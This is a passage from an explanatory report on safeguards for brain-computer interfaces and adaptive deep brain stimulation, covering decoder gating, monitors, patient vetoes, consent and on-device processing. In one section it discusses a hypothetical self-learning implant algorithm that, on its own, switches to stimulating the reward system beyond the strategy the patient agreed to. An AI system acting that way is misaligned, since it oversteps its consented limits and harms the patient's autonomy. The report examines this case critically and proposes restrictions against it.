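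### Turning decoding on and off

The man in Card and colleagues' study turns cursor control on and off by looking at an on-screen button for 0.5 to 1 second. His speech decoder runs continuously and starts producing words when it detects an attempt to speak. He also has a privacy mode, which stops the system from saving data but not from decoding, so an interface needs to make clear whether "off" applies to recording, decoding or output.

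A decoder that starts by itself could pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues studied this in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). Inner speech produced a weaker version of the neural pattern for attempted speech. In the three people tested with whole sentences, a decoder trained only on attempted speech recognized inner speech better than chance.

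Private thoughts were much harder to decode. The decoder picked up rising numbers when two participants silently counted colored shapes, but its output was mostly gibberish when people thought freely about a prompt, such as a favorite movie quote.

For users who want to communicate through attempted speech, Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder on both attempted and inner speech, with all the inner speech labeled as silence. In tests on recordings, the decoder output no words during inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. They have not yet tested it in real time.

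Some users prefer inner speech because attempting to talk is tiring. For them, the team built a mental keyword that unlocks decoding. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because it has an unusual sequence of sounds and people rarely say it otherwise. The test worked as follows:

1. A 68-year-old woman with ALS saw 40 sentences, made from a vocabulary of 50 words, twice each.
2. An asterisk in front of a sentence told her to say the keyword silently before saying the sentence silently.
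3. The software suppressed all output unless it detected the keyword.
4. A trial counted as correct if the decoder produced output after the keyword, or stayed silent when there was none.

The decoder was correct in 98.75% of the 80 trials, which means one error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 93.23% to 99.97%.

This result is promising, but the test was short. Only 40 trials lacked the keyword, so even if none of them unlocked the decoder by mistake, the true rate of false unlocks could be as high as about 7%, or almost 30 leaks a day for someone with 400 daily stretches of private inner speech. The team also built the language model to give equal probability to sentences with and without the keyword, which matched the test. Most inner speech in daily life is private, so the model should give the keyword a lower probability. That would reduce false unlocks but make the decoder miss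 the keyword more often when the user means it.

### Doing nothing when the evidence is weak

A confidence threshold blocks an action unless the decoder gives it a high enough probability. Card and colleagues let the user set the threshold. Their system clicks only if "click" is more probable than "no click" for a minimum share of a 70-millisecond window, and he can change that share with an on-screen sensitivity control. If he gets too many accidental clicks, he can lower the sensitivity, but some intended clicks will then fail.

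GUARDIAN, a safety monitor for robots controlled by EEG, adds several other checks. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, describe how it handles each command. The decoder assigns probabilities to four actions (grasp, release, move and rotate), which the user selects by imagining movements of the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Because decoders are often overconfident, the monitor first mixes these probabilities with an even 25% for each action:

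adjusted probability = α × decoder probability + (1 − α) × 0.25

The value of α is between 0.5 and 0.8, and a lower value means less trust in the decoder. The monitor then checks the signal:

- The entropy of the adjusted probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, must be below 0.75 on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all four equally likely).
- Power between 20 and 45 Hz, where muscle activity shows up, must not be far above the user's baseline.
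- The most likely action must not have switched back and forth too often over the last ten readings.

If the signal passes, the software turns the action into a plan and checks that the object is within reach, the arm's configuration is safe, and the next step can follow from the current one. If any check fails, the robot stays idle.

With α at 0.8, if the decoder gives "grasp" a 90% probability and splits the rest evenly, its output has an entropy of 0.57 and the command passes. If "grasp" gets only 70%, the entropy is 0.79 and the robot does nothing.

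Kim and Parker Jones tested the monitor on recordings from nine healthy people, without moving a robot. Their best decoder chose the right action only 46% of the time. They report that the monitor made the right decision, stopping a wrong command or allowing a right one, in 94.2% of trials, and that it stopped 52.3% of all commands. Those figures imply the following for every 1,000 commands:

| | Monitor stops it | Monitor allows it |
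|---|---|---|
| Right command (460) | 20 false stops | 440 |
| Wrong command (540) | 503 | 37 missed stops |

A robot that made 37 unintended movements a day would still be dangerous near a person's face, and the user would have to repeat more than half of all commands. But 92% of the robot's movements would be intended, up from 46%.

The result is also hard to believe. Low confidence caused most of the stops that Kim and Parker Jones attribute to a failed check. But in their calibration data, the decoder was right about half the time whether its confidence was 35% or 93%, so a check based on confidence can't separate right commands from wrong ones. They also report conflicting results for a confidence threshold alone, with 78% correct decisions in one table and at most 57% in another. For comparison, a monitor that stopped every command would be correct 54% of the time.

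The published settings also conflict with the reported results. For one of the other decoders, α is 0.5, so even when the decoder is completely certain, the entropy is 0.77 and the command fails the check. The monitor should have stopped every command from that decoder, but it reportedly stopped 68%. GUARDIAN's design is worth copying, especially the checks on reach and safe movement, which don't depend on the decoder's confidence. Its accuracy figures need an independent test with a real robot before anyone relies on them.

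### Using the brain's error signal

Researchers at Synchron, a company whose implant sits in a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, have found a signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. The work is unpublished, and Scientific American's report on it gives no accuracy figure. Tom Oxley, the company's chief executive, says the system could use the signal to anticipate the user's next move, which would save time but mean acting on the user's behalf.

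It would be safer to use the error signal only to hold the selection and ask the user to confirm it. A false alarm would then delay the user by about a second, whereas with automatic correction it would replace the option they wanted with one they didn't. Because the signal appears before the user is aware of the mistake, a device that cancels actions based on it is making the decision itself, even though the signal comes from the user's brain.

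### What stops and confirmations cost in a day

Card and colleagues' participant produced 183,060 sentences on 444 days, about 412 a day, averaging 10.7 words each. Suppose a similar user speaks 400 sentences a day, and a detector holds back any sentence it classifies as wrong. Assume it misses 7% of wrong sentences and stops 4.5% of right ones. GUARDIAN's results imply these rates, so they are probably optimistic.

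The number of wrong sentences depends on what counts as wrong. The participant rated 53% of sentences as right the first time, so 47% had at least one error, but he rated only about 8% as incorrect. The last row shows a hypothetical better decoder.

| Share of sentences that are wrong | Wrong sentences per day | Missed stops | False stops | Share of all stops that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
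| 47% (any error) | 188 | 13 | 10 | 5% |
| 8% (rated incorrect) | 32 | 2 | 17 | 36% |
| 1% (a better decoder) | 4 | 0.3 | 18 | 83% |

As the decoder improves, the detector makes fewer useful stops but continues to make false ones. With the better decoder, five out of six stops would be false, and the user would have good reason to turn the detector off. The detector's threshold therefore needs retuning whenever the decoder changes.

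Confirmation doesn't depend on a detector, but it takes time. At the participant's average of 56 words per minute, a sentence of 10.7 words takes 11.5 seconds to say. The newer version of his decoder then takes a median of 1.8 seconds to finalize the text. The table is based on the assumptions that the 56 words per minute covers only speaking time, that confirming takes two seconds to read the sentence and one second to look at a button, and that the keyword takes as long as four ordinary words.

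| Method | Time per sentence | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking time alone | 11.5 s | 56 |
| Output as soon as the text is final | 13.3 s | 48 |
| Confirm only the sentences the detector stops (8% wrong) | 13.6 s | 47 |
| Confirm every sentence | 16.3 s | 40 |
| Say the keyword before every sentence | 17.5 s | 37 |

Confirming every sentence reduces the user's speed by about a sixth compared with automatic output. He would still communicate almost six times as fast as the 6.8 words per minute he managed through an expert interpreter. Confirmation slows short replies proportionally more, because a one-word answer takes about a second to say and looking at a button for one second doubles that time. The other person may have moved on by then.

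Nagarajan suggests matching the control to the stakes as well as the uncertainty, with fast assistance for clear, low-risk actions and explicit confirmation for risky ones. Card and colleagues' interface already allows something like this. Words appear on the screen as the user speaks, and he then chooses whether to have them read aloud or typed into his computer. A designer could keep that arrangement for conversation but always require confirmation before the system sends an email, spends money or moves a robot arm near someone. The user should be able to add confirmations anywhere and remove them where a mistake is easy to undo.

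## Checking whether a veto works when stimulation changes judgment

A DBS patient has to judge the stimulation with the same brain it acts on, so a pause button may protect the patient less well than a confirm button protects a decoder's user. The worry is a short argument:

1. A veto protects the user only if the judgment behind it is independent of the device.
2. Some stimulation changes mood, impulse control or insight.
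3. So the veto can fail when the user needs it most.

The first premise is too strong. Hardly anything a DBS patient feels is fully independent of the implant, yet clinicians program these devices largely by asking patients about tingling, stiffness and slurred speech, and the answers are good enough to use. A veto fails under a narrower condition, when the harmful stimulation also removes the user's wish to object.

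### A mood that changed with one contact

In *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) filmed changes in the mood and behavior of a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, who had a lead in the subthalamic nucleus on each side. To control the tremor in his hands, clinicians raised the voltage on the right and activated the next contact down as well on the left. He had been calm and said little. Fifteen minutes later he was agitated and talkative, kicked and walked backward during a walking test, and couldn't stop laughing. He denied feeling euphoric and had no insight into how impulsive he was.

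Reducing the amplitude helped in the clinic, but after he went home he was still impulsive and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. A local neurologist then changed the settings, and the symptoms went away. Two weeks later the team repeated the original changes one at a time, six hours after his morning medication. He filled in a mood questionnaire, on which a lower score means a better mood, and rated his excitement from 0 to 10.

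| Setting | Mood score | Excitement | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51 | 2–3 | Calm |
| Right lower contact raised to 3.5 V | 43 | 3–4 | Little change |
| Left lower contact added at 2.5 V | −4 | 5 | Ecstatic; paced, squatted in a corner, grabbed an examiner's leg |
| Right lower contact reduced to 2.8 V | −3 | 4 | No change |
| Back to baseline | 46 | 3 | Relatively calm |

His excitement rating barely changed, so an app that recorded only that rating would have shown 5 out of 10 while he was holding on to someone's leg. His score on the questionnaire, which covers several aspects of mood, dropped by 47 points at the same step.

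The voltage on the left was also lower than before, 2.5 V instead of 2.8 V, but it now reached a second contact about 2 mm deeper, closer to the part of the nucleus linked to emotion circuits. A cap on amplitude would have allowed this change. Percept's algorithm can't switch contacts, so it couldn't make this change by itself. But raising the amplitude at a fixed contact also spreads the current further, and Coutinho and colleagues cite work linking elevated mood to amplitudes above 3 V in the lower, inner part of the nucleus.

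His insight came and went. In an earlier episode he had noticed the problem himself and reported feeling "hyper" and "dramatic" at home. In the later one he described doing things he both wanted and didn't want to do, and he went to a neurologist. So his judgment still worked to some extent, but not soon enough to prevent what happened with the waitress.

### How common such changes are

Seritan and colleagues reviewed the charts of 82 patients in *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (2021) and found that nine (11%), including this man, had stimulation-induced elevated mood. The episodes rarely met the formal criteria for mania or for hypomania, its milder form. Coutinho and colleagues give a range of 4 to 15%, but that figure comes from a 2006 review.

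*Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found that hypomania tends to appear early, often during programming, and then pass. Apathy is the more common concern over the following years. In one group of patients, apathy rose from 3% before surgery to 25% after an average of six years, although another study found no change at six months. Clinicians usually reduce dopamine drugs after surgery, which can also cause apathy, so stimulation may not account for all of the increase. Apathy could undermine a veto as much as euphoria, because a patient who has stopped caring may not bother to use it.

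The evidence on impulse control is more encouraging. The dopamine agonists that many people take for Parkinson's disease can cause impulse-control disorders such as compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behavior. Santin, Voulleminot and colleagues, in *Impact of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders*, followed 217 patients for a year after surgery. About 23 had such a disorder beforehand, and all but one of them improved, mainly because they took a lower dose of dopamine agonists. Neither the power of the stimulation nor the position of the contacts made a difference. About eight patients developed a new disorder. On this evidence, surgery is followed by improvement in more people than develop a new problem. But in a small series described in *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions*, six people with Parkinson's stopped gambling after surgery, but two of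 them developed mania that made the gambling worse.

Laboratory results on risk-taking conflict. Pomes and colleagues cite a study by Voon and colleagues in which subthalamic stimulation reduced risky choices in a gambling task. Voon's laboratory has also found that stimulating the electrode's lower contacts makes people with Parkinson's seek more risk, according to the *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. The position of the contact may explain the difference. If it does, predicting how stimulation will affect a patient's judgment requires knowing where it is delivered.

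Rates look higher when DBS is used to treat a psychiatric illness. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* lists small trials of DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), including one that reported hypomania in three of eight patients and another that reported temporary hypomanic symptoms in four of eight. With so few patients, the true rate could be much lower or higher.

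The interview study *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes how these phases felt. After a change in settings, usually a rise in voltage, seven of 18 patients had hypomanic phases that lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed them and wished they would last longer, while two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. Patients whose sex drive increased also disagreed about whether that was welcome. People who enjoy a side effect have little reason to veto it, so these reports support the narrower version of the argument fairly directly.

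The same interviews are evidence against having a device step in whenever mood rises, since some users would see that as taking away a benefit. Users also want different amounts of control. Stecher gave up adaptive mode to get control back, while many people with spinal stimulators rarely adjust theirs.

### Three patients and their choices

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus for chronic pain. She could adjust the stimulator herself and discovered that it produced erotic sensations.

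Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a case description of a woman who liked to run her stimulator at 75% of its maximum amplitude, with short bursts at the maximum. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and often tampered with the device to strengthen its effect. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she demanded the stimulator back after a short break. Portenoy concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation (DBS).

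No algorithm was involved, and she made every adjustment herself. Giving her more control would have made things worse. A lower stimulation limit that only a clinician could raise might have helped, provided she couldn't bypass it by tampering with the device. Her pleas were also a kind of advance instruction, but they failed because she could revoke them as soon as she wanted the stimulator again.

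An off switch can itself be misused. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his stimulator off and on. An app could count rapid switches and alert the clinic.

Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins described a different request in their 2012 paper "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells the case. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe OCD and anxiety. After a battery change, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. His happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8 at 1 V, and they were 3 and 6 at 2 V. At 4 V his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 V he found it "fantastic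 but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

They settled on 3 V, where the patient felt roughly normal. The next day he asked for a higher voltage so he could be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the patient gave in. After a while the patient stopped coming to checkups.

This case is weaker evidence of distorted judgment than it first appears. He made the request at 3 V, in a fairly ordinary mood, and he wanted a state he remembered from the day before. He would probably have given the same answer if asked again at 3 V. His own ratings showed signs of trouble at 5 V, but not at 4 V, where he felt best.

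The paper argues that doctors needn't exceed established therapeutic levels when a patient wants them to, just as patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker. Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus article, replies that everyone is an expert on their own disposition. Both can be right, because a patient may know exactly how 4 V feels without knowing what six months at 4 V would do.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a harder choice, involving a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Three years after his DBS surgery, he was in a manic state that a mood stabilizer didn't relieve. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. Adjusting the stimulation restored his judgment but left him bedridden. No setting in between gave him both sound judgment and mobility, so he could live either in a nursing home with a clear mind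 or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move.

Doctors considered him competent when he was not receiving stimulation, so they asked him to decide then. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

A rule that always favored less stimulation would have overridden his choice. Asking him in the clear state was the best check available, but he couldn't leave his bed then, and that may have influenced his choice as much as mania would have. He might also have changed his mind a year later, and to find out, his doctors would have had to switch off the stimulation and ask again.

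### What makes a choice the patient's own

Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin hold that people are autonomous when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Portenoy's patient craved stimulation but begged others to keep it from her. The man in the video both wanted and did not want to do things. In both cases, a safeguard could be based on what the person endorsed on reflection.

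This account gives less guidance when stimulation also changes how the patient reflects. An OCD patient who enjoys being hypomanic may still endorse that state after reflection. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, note that patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into one coherent story. They add that an implant can become part of who a patient is, so the preferences the patient expresses with it on may be the authentic ones.

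Sara Goering and colleagues instead give a relational account of agency, in which people often need others to recognize what they intend and help them carry it out, and a neurotechnology could also provide this help. On this view, a patient who asks her sister to watch for warning signs keeps her full agency and exercises it with her sister's help.

The case for treating the device itself as such a helper is weaker, because the user can't see how its algorithm reaches decisions, whereas a sister can explain why she is worried. Partly for this reason, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, doubt that a user and an adaptive device could act on shared intentions, since this seems to require each party to be aware of the other's intentions.

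### Consent to an algorithm that finds its own strategy

Tesink and colleagues focus mainly on devices that learn. They imagine patient X, who has depression and agrees to an implant with a self-learning algorithm. Her doctors tell her that it will adapt its stimulation over time and is meant to act on the same serotonin system as the antidepressants she has tried. Several months later, the algorithm detects the start of a depressive episode and begins to stimulate the dopamine reward system. The episode never develops, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and loses some self-control.

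They say X's consent arguably didn't cover this. If a surgeon removing an ovarian cyst notices another problem that isn't life-threatening and operates on that too, the patient's consent to the first procedure doesn't cover the second. Likewise, agreeing to a device that adapts doesn't mean agreeing to anything it might do.

X or her doctor could switch the device off. Tesink and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, because X and her doctor may not know what the algorithm has decided, or how it will affect her, until afterward. Like the OCD patients who enjoyed their hypomania, X may also feel too good to want to stop.

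The paper then discusses who has violated X's rights. Its answer depends on two contested assumptions. The first is that a system that acts autonomously, interacts and adapts can be a minimal moral agent, even without consciousness. The second is about how separate the device is from X. If they are two agents, the device can violate her rights as another person could. If the device has become part of her own agency, the euphoria violates her rights no more than a spontaneous memory would. In an intermediate case, they might sometimes act as one agent and sometimes as two, and it would be hard to tell which.

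A problem with the single-agent view is that a patient's rights would protect her less as the device became more involved in her thinking. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge the risk of protecting the mind too little and suggest that other safeguards may be needed where rights don't apply.

A designer can act on the consent argument without deciding whether an implant is a moral agent. If the patient agreed to changes in amplitude at one contact, the algorithm should be unable to choose another contact. Percept's algorithm already works within such a restriction. In X's case, the restriction would have prevented the switch to the reward system.

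Tesink and colleagues object that requiring a doctor's approval could be harmful when a device has to act quickly, for example to stop a seizure. That is a good reason not to require approval for each stimulation. Approval can still be required for a new strategy, because the device can keep using the approved one while the patient and the clinician consider the change. However, the approved strategy may not stop an episode that occurs in the meantime.

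### No setting gives a neutral judgment

Untreated illness distorts judgment too, so what patients want with stimulation off is not necessarily what they really want. Someone with severe depression may refuse treatment because nothing seems worth the effort, and between seizures, a person with epilepsy may be unable to weigh a decision.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012) gave a gambling task to a 38-year-old man who had DBS for severe alcohol addiction. He chose more carefully with stimulation on than off. This was only one man and one task, but anyone who trusted only the decisions he made with stimulation off would have trusted the less careful ones.

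Switching off the stimulation may not restore the user's earlier state. One 2018 case report is titled *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation*.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert conclude in *Ethical issues relating to deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders* (2017) that DBS raises the same ethical issues as drugs or psychotherapy. The impulse-control data partly support this, since drugs were the larger influence there. But DBS has a practical advantage, because a clinician can change the stimulation in seconds and most of its effects fade within hours, while some psychiatric drugs take weeks to leave the body.

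Meier and D'Sa propose a procedure for DBS patients making medical decisions. If a patient seems unable to decide, the clinician changes the stimulator's state and tries again. If the patient is able to decide, the clinician offers to ask the same question with stimulation on and off. If the answers match, no further action is needed. If they differ, there are five ways to proceed.

| Way to settle the conflict | In its favor | How it fails |
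|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer from the usual device state | The patient will probably live with the result in that state | The usual state may change later |
| Follow the latest answer | Most time to reflect | The device may have been in an unusual state that day |
| Follow the earliest answer | Often given in the usual state | Least time and information |
| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state | They may come to agree with themselves | They still judge from one state or the other, and it takes a lot of clinic time |
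| Redesign the options until both answers match | Removes the conflict | May leave little real choice |

Meier and D'Sa don't say which of their options is best. Adaptive stimulation makes the first harder to apply, because the invented patient has no single usual state. Her stimulation amplitude moves between 1.8 and 3.2 mA every day, so she could make one decision at breakfast and another at four in the afternoon under quite different stimulation. Her clinic should at least record the amplitude at which she answered.

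Because no state is neutral, her clinician can't always trust the answer she gives with stimulation off, but comparing her answers at different amplitudes is still useful. If they differ, the clinician learns that her choice depends partly on a setting and can slow down before acting on it.

### A protocol for one request

Suppose the invented patient's algorithm, which does not measure her mood, has kept her at 3.2 mA most afternoons for three weeks. She feels better than she has in years, sleeps four hours a night and has just ordered a second car. She asks her clinician to raise her upper limit to 3.6 mA, which would let the algorithm deliver about 27% more energy at its peak.

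Her clinic uses this protocol:

1. Before the algorithm starts, she fills in a mood questionnaire, writes an advance instruction and names a trusted person.
2. Decreases take effect immediately.
3. Increases beyond her existing bounds wait three days, and she then has to repeat the request.
4. The clinician asks her the same question at several amplitudes.
5. An approved increase expires after two weeks unless she and the clinician renew it.
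6. The trusted person can call the clinic at any time but can't change a setting.

She wrote an advance instruction telling the clinic not to raise her stimulation if she was sleeping little and spending a lot, even if she asked. This is a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him.

Her earlier instruction may not be legally enforceable. Meier and D'Sa explain that under current law, an earlier decision can't bind a patient who still has the capacity to decide. In England and Wales, the law presumes that capacity, and having a neurostimulator isn't enough to rebut the presumption. Since elevated mood after DBS rarely meets the criteria for mania, she would probably be found to have capacity. Her instruction is therefore least likely to bind her in mild cases, which are the most common.

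Her written instruction can still help. Her clinician is already free to decline an increase, and now knows what she wanted in a calmer month. But the instruction can't justify lowering her stimulation against her will. Her values may also have changed for good reasons since she wrote it, so she should review it every year. The man who chose the psychiatric ward shows that an instruction given with a clear mind won't always favor less stimulation.

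The patient can pause the algorithm or turn stimulation off immediately, without confirming twice. If she does so by mistake, her symptoms will usually return, and she can notice this and reverse the change. A mistaken increase is riskier because it could take away her wish to reverse it. Patients also have a right to refuse treatment, which doesn't include a right to demand more of it.

This step fails if she never uses it, and she may not, because she currently feels wonderful. It could also harm someone who has DBS for depression. If he turned the stimulation down on a bad day, his depression could return and he could lose the desire to turn it back up. The decrease should still take effect immediately, but it should also prompt a call from the clinic the same day.

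The three-day wait screens out passing wishes. One day would be too short, because the OCD patients' hypomanic phases lasted about two days. Three days would outlast most phases like theirs, but hers has lasted three weeks because the stimulation that may be causing it is still running. She repeats the request on the third day, as Synofzik's patient presumably would have.

The rule also needs a broad definition of "increase". The man in the video became ecstatic after a change that lowered the voltage on the left and added a contact, so any new contact, longer pulse or higher rate should count as an increase. She can still get help for stiffness during the wait by raising her lower limit within the bounds her clinician has already tested.

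**The same question in several states.** Her clinician asks whether she wants the higher limit at 1.8, 2.6 and 3.2 mA, always the same length of time after a pill, because medication can change her mood too. The clinician writes down her reasons word for word. If she spends two hours at each amplitude and each interview takes 20 minutes, the test takes seven hours, which the clinic would probably have to spread over three days to keep the medication timing constant.

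She says yes at 3.2 mA because she has her energy back, and yes at 1.8 mA because she is stiff. At 2.6 mA she says no and is worried about the car. Two of her three answers favor the increase, but her reasons weigh against it. Her stiffness at 1.8 mA is a reason to give her more than 1.8 mA, which her present settings already allow, but it is not evidence that she needs 3.6 mA.

Her clinician then reads her the reasons she gave at the other amplitudes, as Meier and D'Sa suggest. She may still stand by her answer. Two hours at 2.6 mA may also be too short to undo the effects of three weeks at 3.2 mA, and she remembers what she said before. She can refuse the test, because a clinician can't make a competent patient change her settings for it. The test shouldn't include turning stimulation off for someone whose illness becomes dangerous without it.

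Suppose she gives the same answer at all three amplitudes and her clinician agrees to try 3.6 mA. The increase expires after two weeks, and the limit automatically returns to 3.2 mA. This is the only step that keeps working if the new setting removes her wish to object, because she doesn't have to notice a problem or want to fix it.

The trial has to be long enough for a problem to appear, and onset times vary widely. The man in the video changed within 15 minutes. In *A single case report of STN-DBS for severe crack-cocaine dependence*, mild hypomania appeared after three hours of stimulation through one contact. In one of the small OCD trials, two of four patients became hypomanic only after several weeks. A two-week trial would miss such late cases, so the clinic should repeat the questionnaire at six weeks if it renews the setting. She may also experience the return to 3.2 mA as a loss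 and ask for more stimulation, as Synofzik's patient did the day after he briefly tried 4 V.

**The trusted person.** Her sister has noticed the short nights and the car, and calls the clinic. A nurse asks the patient to fill in the mood questionnaire again so the clinic can compare her score with the one from before the algorithm. The new score is far lower, and the clinician reduces the upper limit to 2.8 mA with the patient's agreement.

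Her sister might have missed the signs, or said nothing because she liked the patient being livelier. She might also call because of an argument about money. Meier and D'Sa warn that involving a relative brings new influences into the decision and requires the patient's consent.

False alarms would be common even with honest callers. Suppose 11 of 100 patients develop elevated mood, as in Seritan and colleagues' review. If trusted persons report 8 of those 11 and mistakenly report one in ten of the other 89, the clinic gets about 17 calls, and about half are false alarms. With that many false alarms, it is reasonable for the clinic to respond with a phone call and a questionnaire, but not to let the sister turn down the stimulation herself, because a false alarm could then leave the patient unable to walk.

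## Keeping processing on the device and limiting its connections

The protocol for the invented patient assumes that only she and her clinic can change her stimulation. That depends on where her algorithm runs and what can connect to her implant. Her threshold rule is simple enough to run inside the implant. A larger learned model might need to run on a unit she carries or on a company's servers, which would add connections that can fail and people who could interfere.

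### Three places to run an algorithm

| | In the implant | In a worn or handheld unit | On a company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About 0.2 seconds for a simple algorithm | About 0.5 to 1 second | The same, plus an internet delay that varies |
| Cost to the implant's battery | Sensing and computing | Sensing and a radio link that stays on | Same as for a handheld unit |
| Data that leave the body | None needed for control | Brain signals, to a unit the user keeps | Brain signals or decoded output, to a company |
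| Who could change or stop therapy | Anyone who can program the implant | Also anyone who controls the unit | Also the company and anyone who breaks into its servers |

The delays for the first two come from Afshar, Khambhati and colleagues (2013), in *A translational platform for prototyping closed-loop neuromodulation systems*. They put a Medtronic research implant in a sheep and ran the algorithm either inside the implant or on an outside computer. Detecting a brain state inside the implant took about 200 milliseconds, compared with a second on the outside computer, and used nearly 100 times less current.

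An extra second of delay would make no difference to the invented patient, whose algorithm waits two seconds before it reacts and then takes minutes to change the amplitude. But even 200 milliseconds may matter for stopping a seizure, according to the review *Closed-loop neuromodulation*.

Researchers often use an external unit because it can run larger algorithms. In *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment*, implants sent brain signals by Bluetooth to a PC, which sent back commands to change the stimulation. *Epilepsy Personal Assistant Device* describes a mobile unit that monitors brain signals and switches between kinds of stimulation that physicians have defined as safe.

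A handheld unit can run out of battery or get left in another room, so the stimulation limits, fallback mode and pause command should be on the implant. In Afshar and colleagues' system, the external controller could choose only settings within bounds the researchers had set, and it returned the implant to a safe preset if the algorithm malfunctioned. It would be better for the implant to do this itself, because a controller that has crashed or lost its connection can't send the command.

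Some decoder functions can acceptably run on a server, but controlling stimulation from one is a poor choice because an outage would leave the person's treatment dependent on the fallback mode. By comparison, if the chatbot Grok went offline, the Neuralink volunteer who uses it to draft replies would have to write them more slowly.

Where the processing happens also affects how much brain data other people could see. Medtronic's Summit RC+S research implant can stream up to four channels to a tablet at 250 or 500 samples per second, according to *Analysis-rcs-data*. At 250 samples per second, one channel produces 21.6 million samples a day. The 10-minute averages stored by a Percept total 144 values a day, enough to show a clinician the daily pattern.

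But keeping data inside the implant means losing most of it. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (Hwang, Falcone and colleagues, 2026) reports that some responsive epilepsy implants typically save only about five minutes of continuous recording a day.

A good compromise is to develop the algorithm outside the body and run the finished version inside. Afshar and colleagues recorded the sheep's brain signals, built and tested the algorithm on a computer, and then loaded it into the implant. With this approach, detailed recordings leave the body only during setup and later adjustments, and daily treatment doesn't depend on a connection. The approach doesn't suit a controller that keeps learning, unless the implant can also run the learning.

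### How much power an implant can spare

An implant needs between hundreds of microwatts and a few milliwatts of power in total, according to *Neuromodulation in 2035*. In Afshar and colleagues' implant, sensing and the algorithm together used less than 20 microwatts, about a tenth of the power stimulation typically uses. The sensing chip, which Avestruz and colleagues presented in 2008, needed about 5 microwatts per channel. It saved power by measuring the strength of one frequency band in analog circuitry and passing on only five values per second, instead of digitizing the whole signal.

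Learned models need far more power. For each item, the table shows how long a 5 watt-hour battery would last if it powered only that item. Nguyen and colleagues, who trained a controller in a simulated rat brain, used this battery size for their estimates.

| Item | Power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and a simple algorithm (Afshar and colleagues) | Under 0.02 mW | Over 28 years in theory |
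| Continuous stimulation (Nguyen and colleagues' estimate) | 0.32 mW | 1.8 years |
| Small neural network on a low-power chip (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.52 mW | 1.1 years |
| Bandit algorithm on a microcontroller (Gupta and colleagues) | 82.2 mW | 2.5 days |
| Small neural network on a general-purpose AI module (Nguyen and colleagues) | 5,700 mW | 53 minutes |

These lifetimes are useful only for comparison, because real batteries and settings differ. The battery of a Percept PC, the non-rechargeable model, lasts about six years on average. *Neural signal data collection and analysis of Percept™ PC BrainSense recordings* reports that each year of brain-signal monitoring shortens the battery's life by two months. A patient who left monitoring on all the time would need a new implant after a little over five years.

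Rechargeable implants relax the limit. *Closing the Loop With Cortical Sensing* notes that with the rechargeable Summit RC+S, researchers can stream brain data at a patient's home without making replacement surgery necessary much sooner. But rechargeable implants still produce heat, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a safety limit of about 2°C for how much an implant may warm the surrounding tissue, which rules out anything like the 5.7-watt module.

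An algorithm can also save power by reducing stimulation. On the Activa PC+S, an older Medtronic research implant, closed-loop control saves energy overall once it cuts stimulation by more than 6%, according to *A Pilot Study on Data-Driven Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*. The study's algorithm, which treated essential tremor, cut stimulation time by 24% to 80%.

### Fitting a learning controller into an implant

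Nguyen and colleagues' controller is a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons send brief pulses only when they have a signal to pass on. They first trained a network with no limit on how often its neurons fired, then trained a second to imitate it while penalizing frequent firing, because the chip uses less power when fewer neurons fire. In simulation, the second network performed as well as the first with 3.6 times fewer operations.

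The low-power chip collected a second of brain activity, then took 315 milliseconds to make each decision. Its total delay of 1.3 seconds is longer than that of some systems that send the signal out of the body.

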